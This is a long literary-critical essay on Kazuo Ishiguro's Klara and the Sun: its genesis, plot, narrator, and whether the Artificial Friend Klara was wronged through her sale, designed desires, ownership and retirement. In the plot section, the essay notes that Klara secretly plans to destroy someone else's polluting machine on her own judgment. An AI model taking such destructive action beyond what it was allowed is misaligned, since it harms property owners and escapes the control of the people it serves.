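# Klara and the Sun: the devoted Artificial Friend and whether she was wronged

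## The novel and the story of Klara

*Klara and the Sun* is the eighth novel by Kazuo Ishiguro, the British writer who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2017. Its narrator, Klara, is an Artificial Friend (AF), a humanoid, solar-powered robot that parents buy as a companion for a child or teenager. She serves a sick girl named Josie for several years, loves her as far as anyone can tell, and ends up in a scrapyard, unable to move about and apparently content. Faber and Faber published the book in Britain and Knopf in the United States on 2 March 2021. It was longlisted for that year's Booker Prize, and Taika Waititi's film adaptation came out in October 2026.

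Klara resembles two of Ishiguro's earlier narrators. Stevens, the butler in *The Remains of the Day* (1989), gives up love and family for an employer who may not have deserved it. Kathy, in *Never Let Me Go* (2005), is a clone whose society raises her to supply organs. None of the three rebels, but Klara, unlike the others, was designed to want her job.

### How the book began

Ishiguro has told the story of the book's origin several times, and the versions mostly agree. The fullest is in *Kazuo Ishiguro's newest book is an 'emotional reply'*, an interview in Maclean's. Around 2014 someone at his publishing house asked whether he would like to write for children, and he thought of a picture book for four- or five-year-olds. It echoed a game he used to play with his small daughter, Naomi, about the sun going down behind the neighbour's shed. In the outline he gave in Publishers Weekly's *Looking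 for Love with Nobel Laureate Kazuo Ishiguro* (2020), a child too ill to leave her room watches the sunset with her doll until, one night, the two of them get out. Naomi, by then in her twenties and working in a bookshop, told him that he could not possibly give this to children because it would traumatise them, so he kept it for a novel.

The other source was a nastier idea. Ishiguro and his wife were trading plots while driving on a dark country road, and they came up with a thriller in which somebody returns to the family home and gradually comes to suspect that one of the siblings is a robot. He told Publishers Weekly that the two ideas came together, though they can still be told apart in the novel. The doll at the sickroom window became Klara, and the robot sibling presumably became the plan, revealed well into the book, for Klara to replace Josie.

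Ishiguro decided late that Klara would be a machine. In Iowa Public Radio's *Author Kazuo Ishiguro Explores Love, Loneliness And Connection* (2021), he says he knew from the start that she would narrate, but had no idea that she would be an AI. He imagined her as closer to a bear or a doll than to a science fiction android, and he wanted her to keep a toy's hopefulness. In Fresh Air's *Kazuo Ishiguro Draws On His Songwriting Past To Write Novels* (2021), he says he chose an artificial narrator because she arrives with no baggage, and because he wanted her childlike faith in something good and protective to survive the darker things she learns about people. He told Maclean's that he also found it useful that a being built to relieve loneliness would look at all of human life through loneliness.

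Ishiguro also told NPT, Nashville's public television station, that a character who is officially non-human lets a writer exaggerate one human trait and examine it closely. In Klara, that trait is a parent's concern for a child. She bases every decision on what would be best for Josie, which reminded Ishiguro of his own mother. She died while he was writing the book, and he dedicated it to her.

Ishiguro told Iowa Public Radio that his central question was whether human love would change once new technology had changed our sense of what an individual is. That is not quite the same as asking whether anyone wronged Klara, so his comments are of limited help with that question. In Maclean's, he compared Klara's end to what happens to old people whose families no longer need them. On this reading, Klara stands for human parents, and pity for her is really pity for them. The parallel is good up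 to a point, but Klara, unlike a human parent, was built by a company to be devoted and sold in a shop. A reader who wants to know what Klara herself is owed has to take her literally, as a manufactured being with wants of her own, and the plot provides plenty of evidence to consider.

### The world of the novel

The novel is set in the United States at an unspecified point in the future. Ishiguro told Maclean's that he chose America because it seemed to him a young and rather fragile society, which suited a story about people who don't know where they are heading.

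Parents who can afford it and accept the risk have their children "lifted", or genetically edited for academic ability. The procedure can make a child ill or kill her. Instead of going to school, lifted children study at home with tutors who teach them through screens, which Klara calls "oblongs". Their parents arrange "interaction meetings" where they can practise socialising. Rick, Josie's next-door neighbour and friend since early childhood, is clever, but most colleges will not consider him because he is unlifted.

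The adults are not secure either. Machines have taken over skilled work, and people call workers who lose their jobs this way "substituted". Josie's father, a talented engineer, was substituted and now lives apart from the family in a closed community of former professionals that, according to SparkNotes' *Summary*, defends itself with guns. In his Nobel lecture, which Andrew Ervin quotes in The Brooklyn Rail's *Kazuo Ishiguro's Klara and the Sun*, Ishiguro had already warned that gene editing and AI may create "savage meritocracies that resemble apartheid".

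A teenager who studies alone and meets other teenagers by appointment is likely to be lonely, so a family that can afford it buys her an AF. Klara is a B2, and her shop already stocks the newer B3s, which have better cognition and recall but, according to The New York Review of Books, sometimes less empathy.

### The plot

Klara spends the first part of the novel in a city shop, watching the street and learning what she can about people. Josie, who is fourteen, talks to her through the window and promises to come back for her. Illness delays Josie for weeks while newer models fill the shop. When Josie returns, her mother, whom Klara calls the Mother, agrees to buy Klara.

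They live in a remote house with a housekeeper. Josie is gravely ill because she was lifted, and her older sister, Sal, has already died. Klara runs on sunlight and believes that the Sun, whom she thinks of as a person, can heal people too. From Josie's window, he seems to go down into a barn across the fields. As Josie weakens, Klara goes to the barn with Rick's help and asks the Sun to save Josie. In return, she plans to destroy a machine whose fumes once blocked his light from the shop for days.

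Josie, meanwhile, has been sitting for a portrait in the city. At the studio of Mr Capaldi, the supposed artist, Klara learns that he is building a body that looks exactly like Josie. If Josie dies, the Mother wants Klara to take over this body and "continue" Josie by living as her. Klara agrees. The same day she persuades Josie's father to help her wreck the machine. He does this with fluid drained from inside Klara, at some risk to her mind, but the pollution continues.

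When Josie gets worse, Klara returns to the barn and pleads with the Sun again. This time, according to LitCharts' *Klara and the Sun*, she argues that Josie and Rick truly love each other and so deserve the Sun's help. Some days later, when Josie seems close to death, the clouds part. Klara gets the adults to let the light into the bedroom, and Josie wakes and says she feels better. She recovers over the following months, and Ishiguro never explains why.

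Several years then pass in a few pages. Josie and Rick drift apart, other girls come to stay, and Klara moves into a utility room. Capaldi comes to propose taking her apart for research. The Mother sends him away, and SuperSummary's *Klara and the Sun* quotes her as saying that Klara "deserves her slow fade", the gradual running down of an AF retired intact. Josie leaves for college, remarking that Klara may not be there when she gets back. In the closing scene, Klara is sitting in the Yard, a dump for old machines from which she has been telling the story. She is putting her memories in order when the woman who used to manage the shop comes across her and they talk.

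### A narrator who knows very little

In a first-person novel, the reader gets what the narrator notices and how she interprets it, and has to work out the rest. Ishiguro relies on this. "A lot of my effects come from how the narrator experiences the world," he told Dan Stewart in *Kazuo Ishiguro on His New Novel 'Klara and the Sun'* (2021), meaning a world seen from one limited perspective. Some narrators mislead because they are lying, and others, like Stevens, because they can't bear to look at their own lives. Klara's difficulty is simpler, because she observes people extremely well but has almost no background knowledge to help her interpret what she sees.

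Early in the novel, Klara often sees a homeless man and his dog in a doorway across the road from the shop window. One day they lie on the ground for hours without moving, and she concludes: "It was obvious they had died." The next morning the sun is out and both are alive. Readers can see that they were never dead. Klara keeps her first conclusion, as the London Review of Books' *Oh you darling robot* points out, and adds another, that the Sun revived them with a special kind of nourishment. Everything she later does to save Josie is based on this belief.

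Klara's reasoning is sensible given her premises. Sunlight does restore her when she is weak, nobody has told her that the Earth goes round the Sun, and she assumes, as Ishiguro explained to NPT, that the people outside live on sunlight as she does. The reader, who knows more than she does, pieces together a second story behind the one Klara tells, in which a robot prays to a star while a terrified mother has a copy of her daughter made.

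This way of telling makes Klara's case harder to judge. The reader can check her beliefs about the Sun against ordinary knowledge, but has little except what other people say and do in front of her to check how the family treated her and whether she minded. Even some plain facts are missing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Klara and the Sun* observes that we never find out exactly what the Mother does for a living. Hindsight hasn't corrected Klara's beliefs about the Sun, either. Years later, in the Yard, she still won't speak of her bargain, for fear that he might take back the help he gave Josie.

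Klara says she is content, but she has been sincerely wrong about something important for most of the book. That is probably a weaker reason to doubt her than it might seem, because her mistakes are about how the world works, and someone who believes in miracles can still know whether she is happy. A better reason for doubt is that the people who built Klara had an interest in her being content with whatever happened to her.

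### Three terms and three questions

A being has *moral standing* if it matters morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it. A vacuum cleaner has none, so whoever smashes one wrongs at most its owner. Rick's mother unwittingly raises this issue when she first meets Klara and asks whether to treat her as a guest or "like a vacuum cleaner".

The novel can't show that a real robot would have moral standing. As the London Review of Books rightly points out, a writer who makes a robot the narrator has already decided that she has a mind, since otherwise there would be no one to tell the story. This makes the book useless as evidence about machines, but it still works well as a thought experiment. We can assume that Klara thinks and feels roughly as she seems to, and then ask what anyone owed her. Not every reader will accept that assumption. The reviewer for The New Republic finds no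 real interior life in Klara and can't pity her the way one pities Stevens.

*Well-being* is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, which is different from how useful it is to other people or how admirable it is. Klara's years in the house plainly did Josie good, but it is still an open question whether they were good for Klara, even if she would hardly distinguish Josie's good from her own.

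A *designed desire* is one that a maker deliberately built into a being. Klara's wish to serve her child is the obvious case, since it is a large part of what the customer pays for. Humans also have many desires they never chose, which come from their genes and upbringing, but usually nobody planned those with a sale in mind. Not everything Klara wants is designed in this sense, though. She sets her heart on Josie while still in the shop, so she discourages another customer, and the manager reprimands her for it. She also worked out her faith in the Sun for herself. It is hard to say how much of her devotion comes from the manufacturer and how much from Klara herself.

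The complaint that someone wronged Klara contains several questions, which may have different answers.

Whether Klara's life is good for her is a question only about her well-being, separate from whether anyone wronged her. A life can go badly through no one's fault or go well even though it began with a wrong.

Klara's makers never appear in the novel, and they acted before she had lived a single day. They may have wronged her by building her to want a life of service and then putting her up for sale. If she turned out happy, that helps their defence, but it may not be enough, because they also decided in advance what would make her happy.

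The Mother and Josie did not design Klara. Her wishes were already in place when they bought her, so her owners are answerable for how they used those wishes: the plan to have her live as Josie, the utility room, and the Yard. One could excuse them for the design and still blame them for the Yard. One could also think that they were decent enough by the standards of owners, and that the real wrong was done before Josie stopped at the shop window.

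## How Klara is displayed, chosen and bought

By the time Josie stops at the window, Klara has been for sale for a while and has learned that her place in the shop affects how many customers notice her and how much sunlight she gets.

### Places in the shop

At the start of *Klara and the Sun*, Klara stands in the middle of the shop with Rosa, the AF she knows best. They can see a little more than half of the window. The shop's manager, whom Klara calls Manager, lets them walk to the front to take in the Sun's light, but they have to return after a minute or two, and at first they worry that they will grow weaker away from it. A boy AF called Rex assures them that the Sun can reach them anywhere. He then teases Klara for greedily using up a patch of light on the floor, and adds that something is already wrong with the AFs at the back of the shop. Klara decides he is joking, but she senses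 that most of the AFs would rather not talk about this.

The AFs know that anyone coming in looks first at the front alcove, although the Manager tells them that customers are as likely to choose them in one position as in another. Two AFs on a table at the back swing their legs because the Manager has told them to, and an AF who attracts special interest must smile and keep still. Rex does this while a girl strokes his arm, but her mother doubts how well his model absorbs sunlight, and they leave without him. *Nothing New under the Sun* (Parkes, 2022) quotes the passage in which Rex keeps smiling until they have gone and shows no sadness afterwards. A pleasant expression on an AF's face, including Klara's, is therefore poor evidence of how the AF feels.

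The window is the best place for both light and buyers. Klara also wants to be there for a reason that has "nothing to do with the Sun's nourishment or being chosen": she has always longed to see the outside in all its detail, which she says is unusual in an AF. When the grid goes up on her first morning there, she is so excited that she nearly forgets about the Sun.

### Josie's question and the Manager's rule

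On Klara's fourth morning in the window, Josie comes up to the glass and tells her that Klara is the AF she has been looking for. The following week Josie returns with her mother, who watches from a distance. Josie asks whether Klara really wants to come home with her. "I don't want you coming against your will," she explains. She says that if Klara didn't want to come, she would tell her mother that they couldn't have her. Klara nods. Josie also warns her that some days she isn't well, because she hates it when people pretend that everything is perfect.

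Then Josie stays away, and the Manager moves Klara back from the window. Some time later, a twelve-year-old girl with spiky hair comes in with her father, takes Klara's hand and decides she wants her. Klara ought to smile, but she looks past the girl at a shelf of coffee cups. The Manager, who has been watching, tells the father that Klara is one of the shop's finest but that the new B3s have just arrived, and the father is keen to see them. The girl squeezes Klara's hand again and insists. After a long wait, she lets go and Klara's arm drops.

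The Manager has understood what Klara was doing and tells her so afterwards, saying, "It's for the customer to choose the AF, never the other way round." She says she won't help Klara like this again and warns that children make promises all the time, but usually they never come back, or they come back and pick a different AF.

The New York Review of Books calls Klara's behaviour "Bartleby-like", after Herman Melville's clerk, who answers his employer's requests by saying he would prefer not to. The comparison fits, since Klara doesn't argue or run away but withholds what the customer expects. Nemati Ziarati, Pirnajmuddin and Abbasi (2026), in *The Sun and the Market*, an article on the novel's economics, take the episode as proof that she has attachments of her own. That seems right, but it doesn't explain where the attachment came from. A company might well design a child's companion to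 attach itself to the first child who asks, in which case Klara has only bonded a few weeks early, before anyone has paid. Or she may be keeping what she regards as a promise, as LitCharts suggests. Either way, her makers could hardly have specified that she should want Josie in particular. The London Review of Books makes a related point by comparing her with Corduroy, the toy bear in Don Freeman's picture book. Corduroy comes to life when a girl chooses him, whereas Klara thinks and wants things before anyone chooses her.

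Josie's question can be reconciled with the Manager's rule, though the first gives Klara a say and the second seems to deny her one. Josie is offering a favour, and the Manager is explaining who has the power. Josie can't guarantee that a no from Klara would count, and can only promise to speak to her mother, who pays. Klara's yes has even less force, since she gives it in the window and then stays in the shop for weeks. Her refusal of the other girl succeeds only because the Manager decides to help.

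Stenseke (2022), in *The Morality of Artificial Friends in Ishiguro's Klara and the Sun*, distinguishes the capacity for autonomy from being granted autonomy. Klara clearly has preferences and can act on them, but whether they make any difference depends on a human who is free to ignore them. The Nation makes a similar point about Josie, who has enough empathy to ask for Klara's consent, but not enough to undo the inequality on which their relationship is based.

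### The B3s and the Mother's test

The first B3s are three boys, and the Manager moves Klara and Rosa across the shop to make room for them. As more B3s arrive, they edge away from the older AFs so that customers will see them as a separate group. A boy and his mother buy Rosa on a day that seems ordinary to Klara, and soon Rex goes too. The Manager gives Klara a second turn in the window, alone this time, for six days and at what she calls "a special price". No one buys her, and ten days later she is standing in the rear alcove, where she can see very little.

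Klara's price falls in these weeks because the newer B3s are on sale in the same shop, although she is no worse than before and has, if anything, learned a good deal. Ranking the B3s above B2s like Klara may not even have matched what buyers wanted. Years later, the Manager tells Klara that she herself could never feel towards the B3s as she did towards the B2s, and that customers never really took to them either, despite their technical advances. But customers only find out how they feel about an AF after they have paid, so the newer model gets the higher price and the better place in the shop.

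When Josie finally returns, Klara hears her from the alcove and doesn't call out. Josie can't find Klara, and the Manager suggests a B3. The Manager offers to check the back of the shop only after Josie says that they must be too late, and then returns with Klara.

The Mother still wonders about a B3. The Manager tells her that if she had to name just one of Klara's qualities, it would be her "appetite for observing and learning", which has given Klara a more sophisticated understanding than any other AF in the shop, including the B3s. LitCharts observes that this is the opposite of what the Manager told the last family. A few weeks earlier, she had steered a father away from Klara and towards the newer models. Both times, she has to persuade a customer to help Klara get what she wants.

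The Mother tests the claim by questioning Klara about Josie, and Klara gets everything right. She describes Josie's walk, noting a possible weakness in the left hip and a right shoulder that Josie protects from sudden movement. The Mother wants more than a description and asks, in a line quoted in LitCharts' *Artificial Friend Quotes in Klara and the Sun*, "Will you please reproduce for me Josie's walk?" Klara does it with everyone watching, while the Mother stares so intensely that she seems to look right through Klara. The Mother then agrees to buy her.

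This is an odd thing to ask of a companion, since a lonely girl doesn't need a friend who can copy her limp. It makes sense only once the reader knows that the Mother wants an AF who could continue Josie. The test suggests that she chose Klara because she needed an AF that could study her daughter closely, and Klara had just shown that she was very good at it. This explanation is less flattering to the Mother than that of Nemati Ziarati and colleagues, who see her choice of the older model as a humane preference, an instinctive resistance to the commercial belief that the newest model is best.

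### Whether Klara's yes is consent

Stenseke assesses Klara's autonomy with three conditions from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard work on medical ethics. The conditions are meant for ordinary competent people, not ideal reasoners. A person chooses autonomously if they act intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences that determine what they do. Stenseke finds that Klara's conduct in general meets the first two conditions, but he isn't sure about the third. Whether her nod to Josie was consent is a narrower question, and the understanding condition is harder to meet there than he allows.

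Intention is easy to establish. Klara gave no response to the girl with the spiky hair, who was also a customer, even at some risk to her own prospects. Since Klara can withhold a yes, it is reasonable to suppose that she means it when she nods, and is not nodding only because AFs have instructions to please customers.

Stenseke is right that Klara reasons well, plans ahead and reads other people's intentions, but whether she understands enough to consent also depends on how much she knows about the life she is agreeing to. A highly intelligent patient hasn't properly consented to an operation if her surgeon kept quiet about the main risk.

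Klara has some idea of the life ahead of her and that it can go wrong. Josie has told her about the illness and promised that she will live in Josie's bedroom, "not in some cupboard or anything". From the window, Klara has noticed that AFs on the street speed up and turn their faces away as they pass the shop, and she wonders whether they are afraid of newer models like herself and Rosa. She has also watched a boy AF trailing wearily behind his child, and Magzter's *The Radiant Inner Life of a Robot* quotes her wondering what it would be like "to know that your child didn't want you".

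Klara doesn't know that the Mother may one day want her to stop living as Klara, and nobody has told her what happens to AFs when their children grow up. The Mother mentions a "slow fade" only near the end of the novel, and *Klara and the Sun (Kazuo Ishiguro, 2021)*, an essay on the website Booker Horror, points out that readers haven't heard of it before then. Ishiguro never reveals what becomes of AFs that the shop can't sell. If Klara doesn't know, she can't compare life with Josie to going unsold.

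Klara would almost certainly have agreed in the shop even if she had known about the plan to continue Josie, since she agrees to it when she does learn of it. That makes the silence less harmful, but she still should have been told, just as a surgeon should explain an operation even to a patient who always agrees. By the time Klara hears of the plan, she is living in the Mother's house and devoted to Josie, which makes it harder to refuse than it would have been in the shop.

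Stenseke is troubled by the condition that requires an absence of controlling influences. He thinks the makers probably built in some obedience, partly for safety and partly because an AF who sometimes declined to be a friend would be hard to sell. Klara devises elaborate plans of her own, but always with the aim of doing what is best for Josie. He argues that even her curiosity is ultimately a means of serving others. Her excitement in the window counts against that claim. She studies passers-by to become a better AF, but she also tells us that she wants to see the street for its own sake. The makers don't seem to have directed all her wishes towards service, though they surely gave her the wish to be some child's AF.

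The shop applies pressure too, since the Manager moves AFs back from the light when they fail to sell. That pressure probably didn't make Klara say yes. When Josie asks her, she is sitting in the window with plenty of sunlight, and she later risks her chances of being bought by refusing another customer.

The remaining objection to Klara's consent is that her wish was built in, but there is a good reply. Humans have unchosen desires too, and nobody thinks that a woman's lifelong wish for children controls her in a way that cancels her choices. If unchosen desires ruled out consent, no human could consent to anything either. Stenseke makes part of this reply when he observes that we grant autonomy to people with unselfish motives, and even praise those motives, so Klara's devotion to someone else can't disqualify her.

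This shows that a desire can be unchosen and still support consent. It is less convincing in Klara's case, because the company that profits from her consent also made her want to give it. Suppose an estate agent could slip visitors a pill that made them long to own a house, any house. They might still compare houses sensibly and turn some down. We would believe that they preferred the one they bought, but we wouldn't accept their eagerness to buy as proof that the agent had treated them fairly.

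Klara really does choose Josie over another girl, but without knowing facts that matter. Nobody asks whether she wants to be for sale, and given how the company made her, her answer would tell us little.

### What an owner may do

Once the Mother has paid, Klara belongs to the family, and Josie's promises to her depend on Josie's goodwill. Josie keeps the promise about the cupboard until she is nearly grown up, when Klara moves into the utility room. Ishiguro never sets out the law on AFs, so readers have to infer an owner's rights from what people do without being stopped.

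The shop sells Rosa with no regard for her friendship with Klara. Nothing suggests that a family couldn't resell an AF in the same way, although nobody tries to resell Klara. An owner can also plan to alter an AF. When Klara asks what would happen to her present body if she had to continue Josie, the Mother replies, "What does it matter?" and calls it "just fabric". Replacement by newer models is so normal that the AFs in the shop already expect it, as Parkes notes.

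The clearest case is Capaldi's request to take Klara apart. He asks Klara herself, and says please, but the Mother refuses before Klara can answer. This is perhaps the kindest thing the Mother does for Klara, and she does it as an owner protecting her property. If she had liked the idea, it is hard to see who would have stopped Capaldi. Klara's agreement isn't needed to send her to the Yard either.

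Critics who read Klara as a commodity therefore have plenty of evidence. Parkes considers planned obsolescence the key to the novel, meaning the practice of keeping up demand by selling things that buyers will eventually have to replace. He contrasts Klara with Stevens, Ishiguro's butler, who is left behind by historical changes that nobody intended, whereas the business of selling AFs depends on their going out of date. Parkes sees the same process affecting the novel's humans, including Josie's father and even Capaldi, whose trade is in danger once the public turns against AFs. This describes the society well, but it can obscure the fact that nobody owned Josie's father or could store him in a utility room when he lost his job, which matters a great deal to Klara's case.

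Nemati Ziarati and colleagues concentrate on care as a product. They describe Klara's attention to Josie's hip and shoulder as unpaid emotional labour, which her owners depend on and undervalue, and they argue that the family values her only as long as she is useful. The Mother's insistence on a slow fade is some evidence against the second claim, since by then she has no further use for Klara but still thinks Klara deserves something. The article is also inconsistent about Klara. At one point it attributes her devotion to programmed servitude and denies that it is love, yet it treats her coldness to the girl with the spiky hair as the loyalty of a sentient being.

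The Nation draws a more useful contrast with *Never Let Me Go*. In that novel, people can take the clones' organs because they manage not to think of them as human. The families who buy AFs must instead treat them as someone to know and confide in, because they have paid for that closeness. The Manager's sales pitch supports this reading, since she advertises how well Klara understands people. That understanding is also one of the best reasons to think Klara's own wishes should have counted in the sale.

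## What Klara wants and what she gives up for Josie

Klara still has wishes of her own after the Mother buys her. She loves watching the sunset and trying to understand people, and she would rather not be harmed. But when one of these wishes conflicts with what she thinks is good for Josie, she gives it up, usually so quickly that nobody notices she had it.

### Josie's good comes first

Stenseke describes Josie's well-being as Klara's primary preference and Klara's preferences for herself as secondary. This ranking is unusually strict, since Klara's own wishes seem to decide what she does only when Josie's well-being isn't at stake.

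On an ordinary evening Klara gives up little for Josie. Her favourite view is the sunset over Mr McBain's barn, from the back window of Josie's bedroom. One night, as SuperSummary relates, Josie breaks off a conversation with her mother to take Klara upstairs to see it. Stenseke takes this as a sign that Josie cares what Klara likes, because she risks making her mother angry. But Klara, he observes, never demands that anyone respect such wishes, so she sees the sunset when Josie thinks of it.

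The interaction meeting at Josie's house is a harder case. Some of the lifted boys propose throwing Klara around like a toy. When someone asks Josie why she didn't get a B3, she answers, "Now I'm starting to think I should have." Rick, whom the guests also look down on, defends Klara. Klara judges the boys mildly: "They have rough ways, but they may not be so unkind." She thinks they behave like this because they fear loneliness, and that perhaps Josie does too.

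That may well be right about the boys, but Klara doesn't mention what it was like to be the thing they wanted to throw. Her silence doesn't mean she felt nothing, since AFs learn in the shop to keep a pleasant face whatever happens. Still, she plainly doesn't see Josie's disloyalty as a reason to do less for her.

Putting Josie first is different from obeying her. Klara plans in secret to save Josie, and her plans include destroying somebody else's property. Klara also wants to be useful, but she puts Josie's needs ahead of that too. When Josie cries out one night, Klara offers to do whatever she needs, but Josie insists on having her mother, who stays until Josie is asleep.

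Klara also puts Josie's good above her own principles. She tells the Sun that Josie has done nothing unkind, although she has seen Josie be unkind to both Rick and Klara herself. Later she admits to the Sun that favouritism is wrong, then asks him to favour Josie anyway. Klara is gentle with nearly everyone, but she is devoted to one girl, and it is fortunate for other people that saving Josie never requires hurting them.

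### How Klara comes to believe in the Sun

Klara's belief that the Sun can heal starts from the fact that he feeds AFs. Ungureanu and Maleeva (2025), in *Bioengineering, AI Spirituality, and Environmental Crisis*, quote her explaining that after a few hours without the Sun, an AF grows lethargic and begins to worry that he has a fault that will keep any family from wanting him. Klara experiences sunlight as a gift from someone kind, and nobody corrects her. When she asks Josie why the Sun would go to a barn to rest, Josie jokes that he ought to have a palace.

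Klara isn't especially gullible. When Rex teases her about the patch of light on the shop floor, she immediately considers that the light may have faded "by chance" just as she touched it, so she understands that one event can follow another without being caused by it.

So it is a little surprising that Klara doesn't think of chance when the homeless man she calls Beggar Man turns out to be alive. This is probably because she was so sure he had died. Chance could explain why a sleeping man woke when the sun came out, but anyone who thought she had seen a dead man come back to life would look for an extraordinary cause.

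Klara forms two more beliefs about the Sun from what she sees through the shop window. An elderly man and woman, Raincoat Man and Coffee Cup Lady, meet in the street, apparently after a long separation, and hold each other. Klara notices the Sun pouring his light on them and concludes that he is happy when people who love each other are together. Then a machine with three funnels, which she calls the Cootings Machine, fills the street with smoke. Ishiguro never explains what it does, and The Christian Century suggests this may be because Klara can't explain it herself. After four days of what she calls Pollution, she feels weaker. The smoke keeps the Sun from her, so she assumes it is his enemy as well as hers.

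When Josie becomes weaker, Klara reasons that the Sun can restore her, since he restores AFs every day and has restored a man. But sunlight already comes into Josie's bedroom and she is still ill, so Klara concludes that Josie needs the Sun's "special help", which is different from ordinary nourishment. According to Shadurski (2025), in *Confronting the Anthropocene with an Artificial Friend*, Klara thinks Pollution is making it hard for the Sun to send this help.

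This distinction makes the belief very hard to disprove. Klara can count any sunny day on which Josie fails to improve as a day without special help, and only Josie's recovery could show that the help had come.

### The first plea and the loss of fluid

Klara decides to ask the Sun in person, at the barn, just before sunset. The fields are rougher than she expected and she stumbles, and Rick, who has been watching from his window, comes out and carries her on his back. When they arrive, she sees that the Sun is going down somewhere beyond the barn, so the barn can't be his resting place. She decides that he must stop there on his way, and she still doesn't doubt that he is listening.

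Klara makes her request silently, because she thinks the Sun doesn't need words. SuperSummary quotes her remembering a bull that stared at her angrily, as if she had no right to pass its field, and she worries that the Sun may be insulted too. She asks him to help Josie as he helped Beggar Man, and offers to find the Cootings Machine and "put an end to its Pollution". Then the light goes, and she takes the "friendly darkness" as a sign that he agrees.

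Klara gets her chance to destroy the machine on the trip to the city, the same day the Mother and Capaldi ask her to continue Josie. At the studio, before they explain what they want from her, she interrupts to suggest that they may not need a new Josie. Later, she tells Josie's father that destroying the machine will help his daughter, but that she can't say why. He is an engineer and knows that P-E-G Nine, a fluid inside Klara's head, would ruin it. According to LitCharts, he says she could perhaps still function with half her supply. He doesn't recommend it and says any damage would be to her thinking, but she tells him to go ahead.

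He treats Klara better than the shop did in one respect, because he explains the main risk and lets her decide. But he doesn't know what she hopes to get in return, and she can't find out that she will get nothing.

By evening Klara has trouble recognising people. Shadurski quotes her description of figures that look "as if constructed out of cones and cylinders". Her sense of direction begins to return the same night, but it is unclear whether she suffers lasting damage. Years later, in the Yard, her memories have started to overlap, which could come from the missing fluid or from age.

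On the drive home, Klara sees another Cootings Machine, bigger than the first and producing more smoke. She concludes that the Sun hasn't acted because she has failed to keep her side of the bargain, though a human observer might conclude that wrecking machines is pointless or that the Sun had never agreed to anything.

### The second plea and the recovery

Eleven days after the trip, Josie begins to get worse, and Rick tells Klara that the doctor and the Mother have given up hope. Klara has nothing left to trade, so she needs a different argument. SuperSummary quotes her asking Rick whether the love between him and Josie is "a true and lasting one". He says it is, and that evening he carries her to the barn again.

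Klara first apologises to the Sun for the Pollution and asks him not to hold her failure against Josie. According to LitCharts, she tells him that she willingly gave up some of her fluid and would have given more, even all of it. Then she reminds him of Raincoat Man and Coffee Cup Lady and argues that Josie and Rick love each other in the same way.

When the Sun has nearly set, one bright spot remains in the barn. Klara turns round and finds seven sheets of glass leaning against a wall, each with a different reflection of the Sun's face. Some look unfriendly and others kind. She knows that these are reflections and that the Sun isn't in the barn, but she still searches his expression for an answer and leaves hoping she has persuaded him.

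Several days later, the Mother and Rick are talking downstairs when the light changes. Klara interrupts and says they must all go up to Josie at once. The housekeeper wants to close the blinds so Josie can sleep, but Klara gets her way and the light covers the bed. When Josie wakes up feeling better, the Mother says they should assume nothing.

The critic Leblond writes only that "something takes place", and it is hard to be more definite. Ungureanu and Maleeva ask whether Josie recovers because of Klara's sacrifice, the love between Josie and Rick, or coincidence, and they leave the question open, as Ishiguro does. He never names the illness or gives a doctor's explanation of the recovery. Josie had been ill for weeks before she was well enough to return to the shop for Klara, so her condition evidently went up and down, and she could have recovered naturally on a sunny morning.

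Ishiguro chose to have Josie's recovery coincide with the burst of sunlight that Klara had asked for. In real life, that timing would be poor evidence that sunlight cured her, but because the author chose it, it is reasonable to read the scene as a miracle. Still, the novel doesn't establish the miracle as a fact, as it does Josie's illness.

The rest of the story fits Klara's theory badly. She promised the Sun an end to Pollution and that Josie and Rick's love would last, but there was another machine, and the two drift apart while Josie stays well. Klara notices this and worries that the Sun will feel cheated or misled and will punish them, so she is still afraid even after Josie recovers.

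### Faith, mistake or parable

Ishiguro says in TimesLIVE's *The way we love now* (2021) that he has never been religious, and that making the Sun a kind of god began as a sort of joke, because Klara runs on solar power. Many readers have still taken her religion seriously, and the text gives them good reason to, since Klara prays, makes an offering, pleads for someone else, looks for signs and fears punishment. Fathom's *Robot's Progress* compares the barn to a temple that the Sun fills with his presence. The reviewer thinks Ishiguro cares less about whether Klara has a soul than about what her soul does.

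Front Porch Republic's *Ishiguro's New Novel Contemplates the Relationship between Humans, Machines, and the Natural* (2022) contrasts Klara's faith with Capaldi's advice to the Mother: "It's not faith you need. Only rationality." He means the Mother should accept his evidence that a copy can be Josie. While he and the Mother prepare for Josie's death, only Klara has a plan to keep her alive. Her plan is hopeless by any ordinary standard, but its aim is much better than theirs.

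Beejay Silcox, reviewing the novel for Australian Book Review, is less admiring and calls it "a parable of idolatry". She argues that people have built a mind in their own image and shouldn't be surprised that it invents a god. Idolatry means worshipping something that isn't divine, so Silcox comes close to saying that Klara is mistaken.

Stenseke says so outright, citing the Sun as an example of the wrong conclusions that any fallible being may draw from imperfect information. The New York Review of Books compares Klara in her shop window to the prisoners in Plato's allegory of the cave, who have seen only shadows on a wall and take them for the whole world. The anthropologist Beth Singler, in *Klara and the Sun belief in robots* (2021), observes that Klara builds her belief from the evidence she has, and is reminded of Isaac Asimov's 1941 story "Reason", in which a robot on a space station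 reasons its way to a religion that has no place for the humans who built it. Two engineers tell Asimov's robot the truth, and it rejects what they say. Klara has a better excuse for her mistake, because nobody ever tells her the truth.

Error best explains how Klara's belief in the Sun begins, since every step goes back to something she saw, or thought she saw, from the window. It explains less well why the belief lasts. By the end she has learned that the barn isn't the Sun's home, that his face in it was a reflection, and that her attack on the machine achieved nothing. By then her belief seems closer to faith. She loves Josie and has no other way to help her, so she would have to give up on her if she stopped believing in the Sun.

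Ryan Overbey, a scholar of religion, allows for both in *Klara's Religion* (2023). He discusses Max Müller, the nineteenth-century scholar who thought that gods arose by a kind of accident when people turned nouns for things in nature into names. Klara's phrase "the Sun on his journey" is an example. He also discusses Pascal Boyer, who holds that evolution made human minds quick to see an agent where there is none. But Overbey finds these explanations inadequate for Klara and prefers Donovan Schaefer's view that religion grows out of feeling and the body and may not be limited to humans. That view suits her because she has felt the Sun's strength in her body since before she knew anything else about the world.

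The ecological readings begin with Klara's response to the smoke. She always writes Pollution with a capital letter, it makes her physically weak, and she connects it with Josie's illness. Ungureanu and Maleeva see in her a new kind of nature religion, whose god is part of nature and whose enemy is the machine that hides him. In Shadurski's reading, Klara learns from the second Cootings Machine that pollution has many sources. He also notes that she distrusts a chemical plant on sight, even after the Mother assures her it is clean. *From Exclusion to Care* (2026), an article in Midwest Quarterly, goes further and reads her care for others as a model for human survival on Earth.

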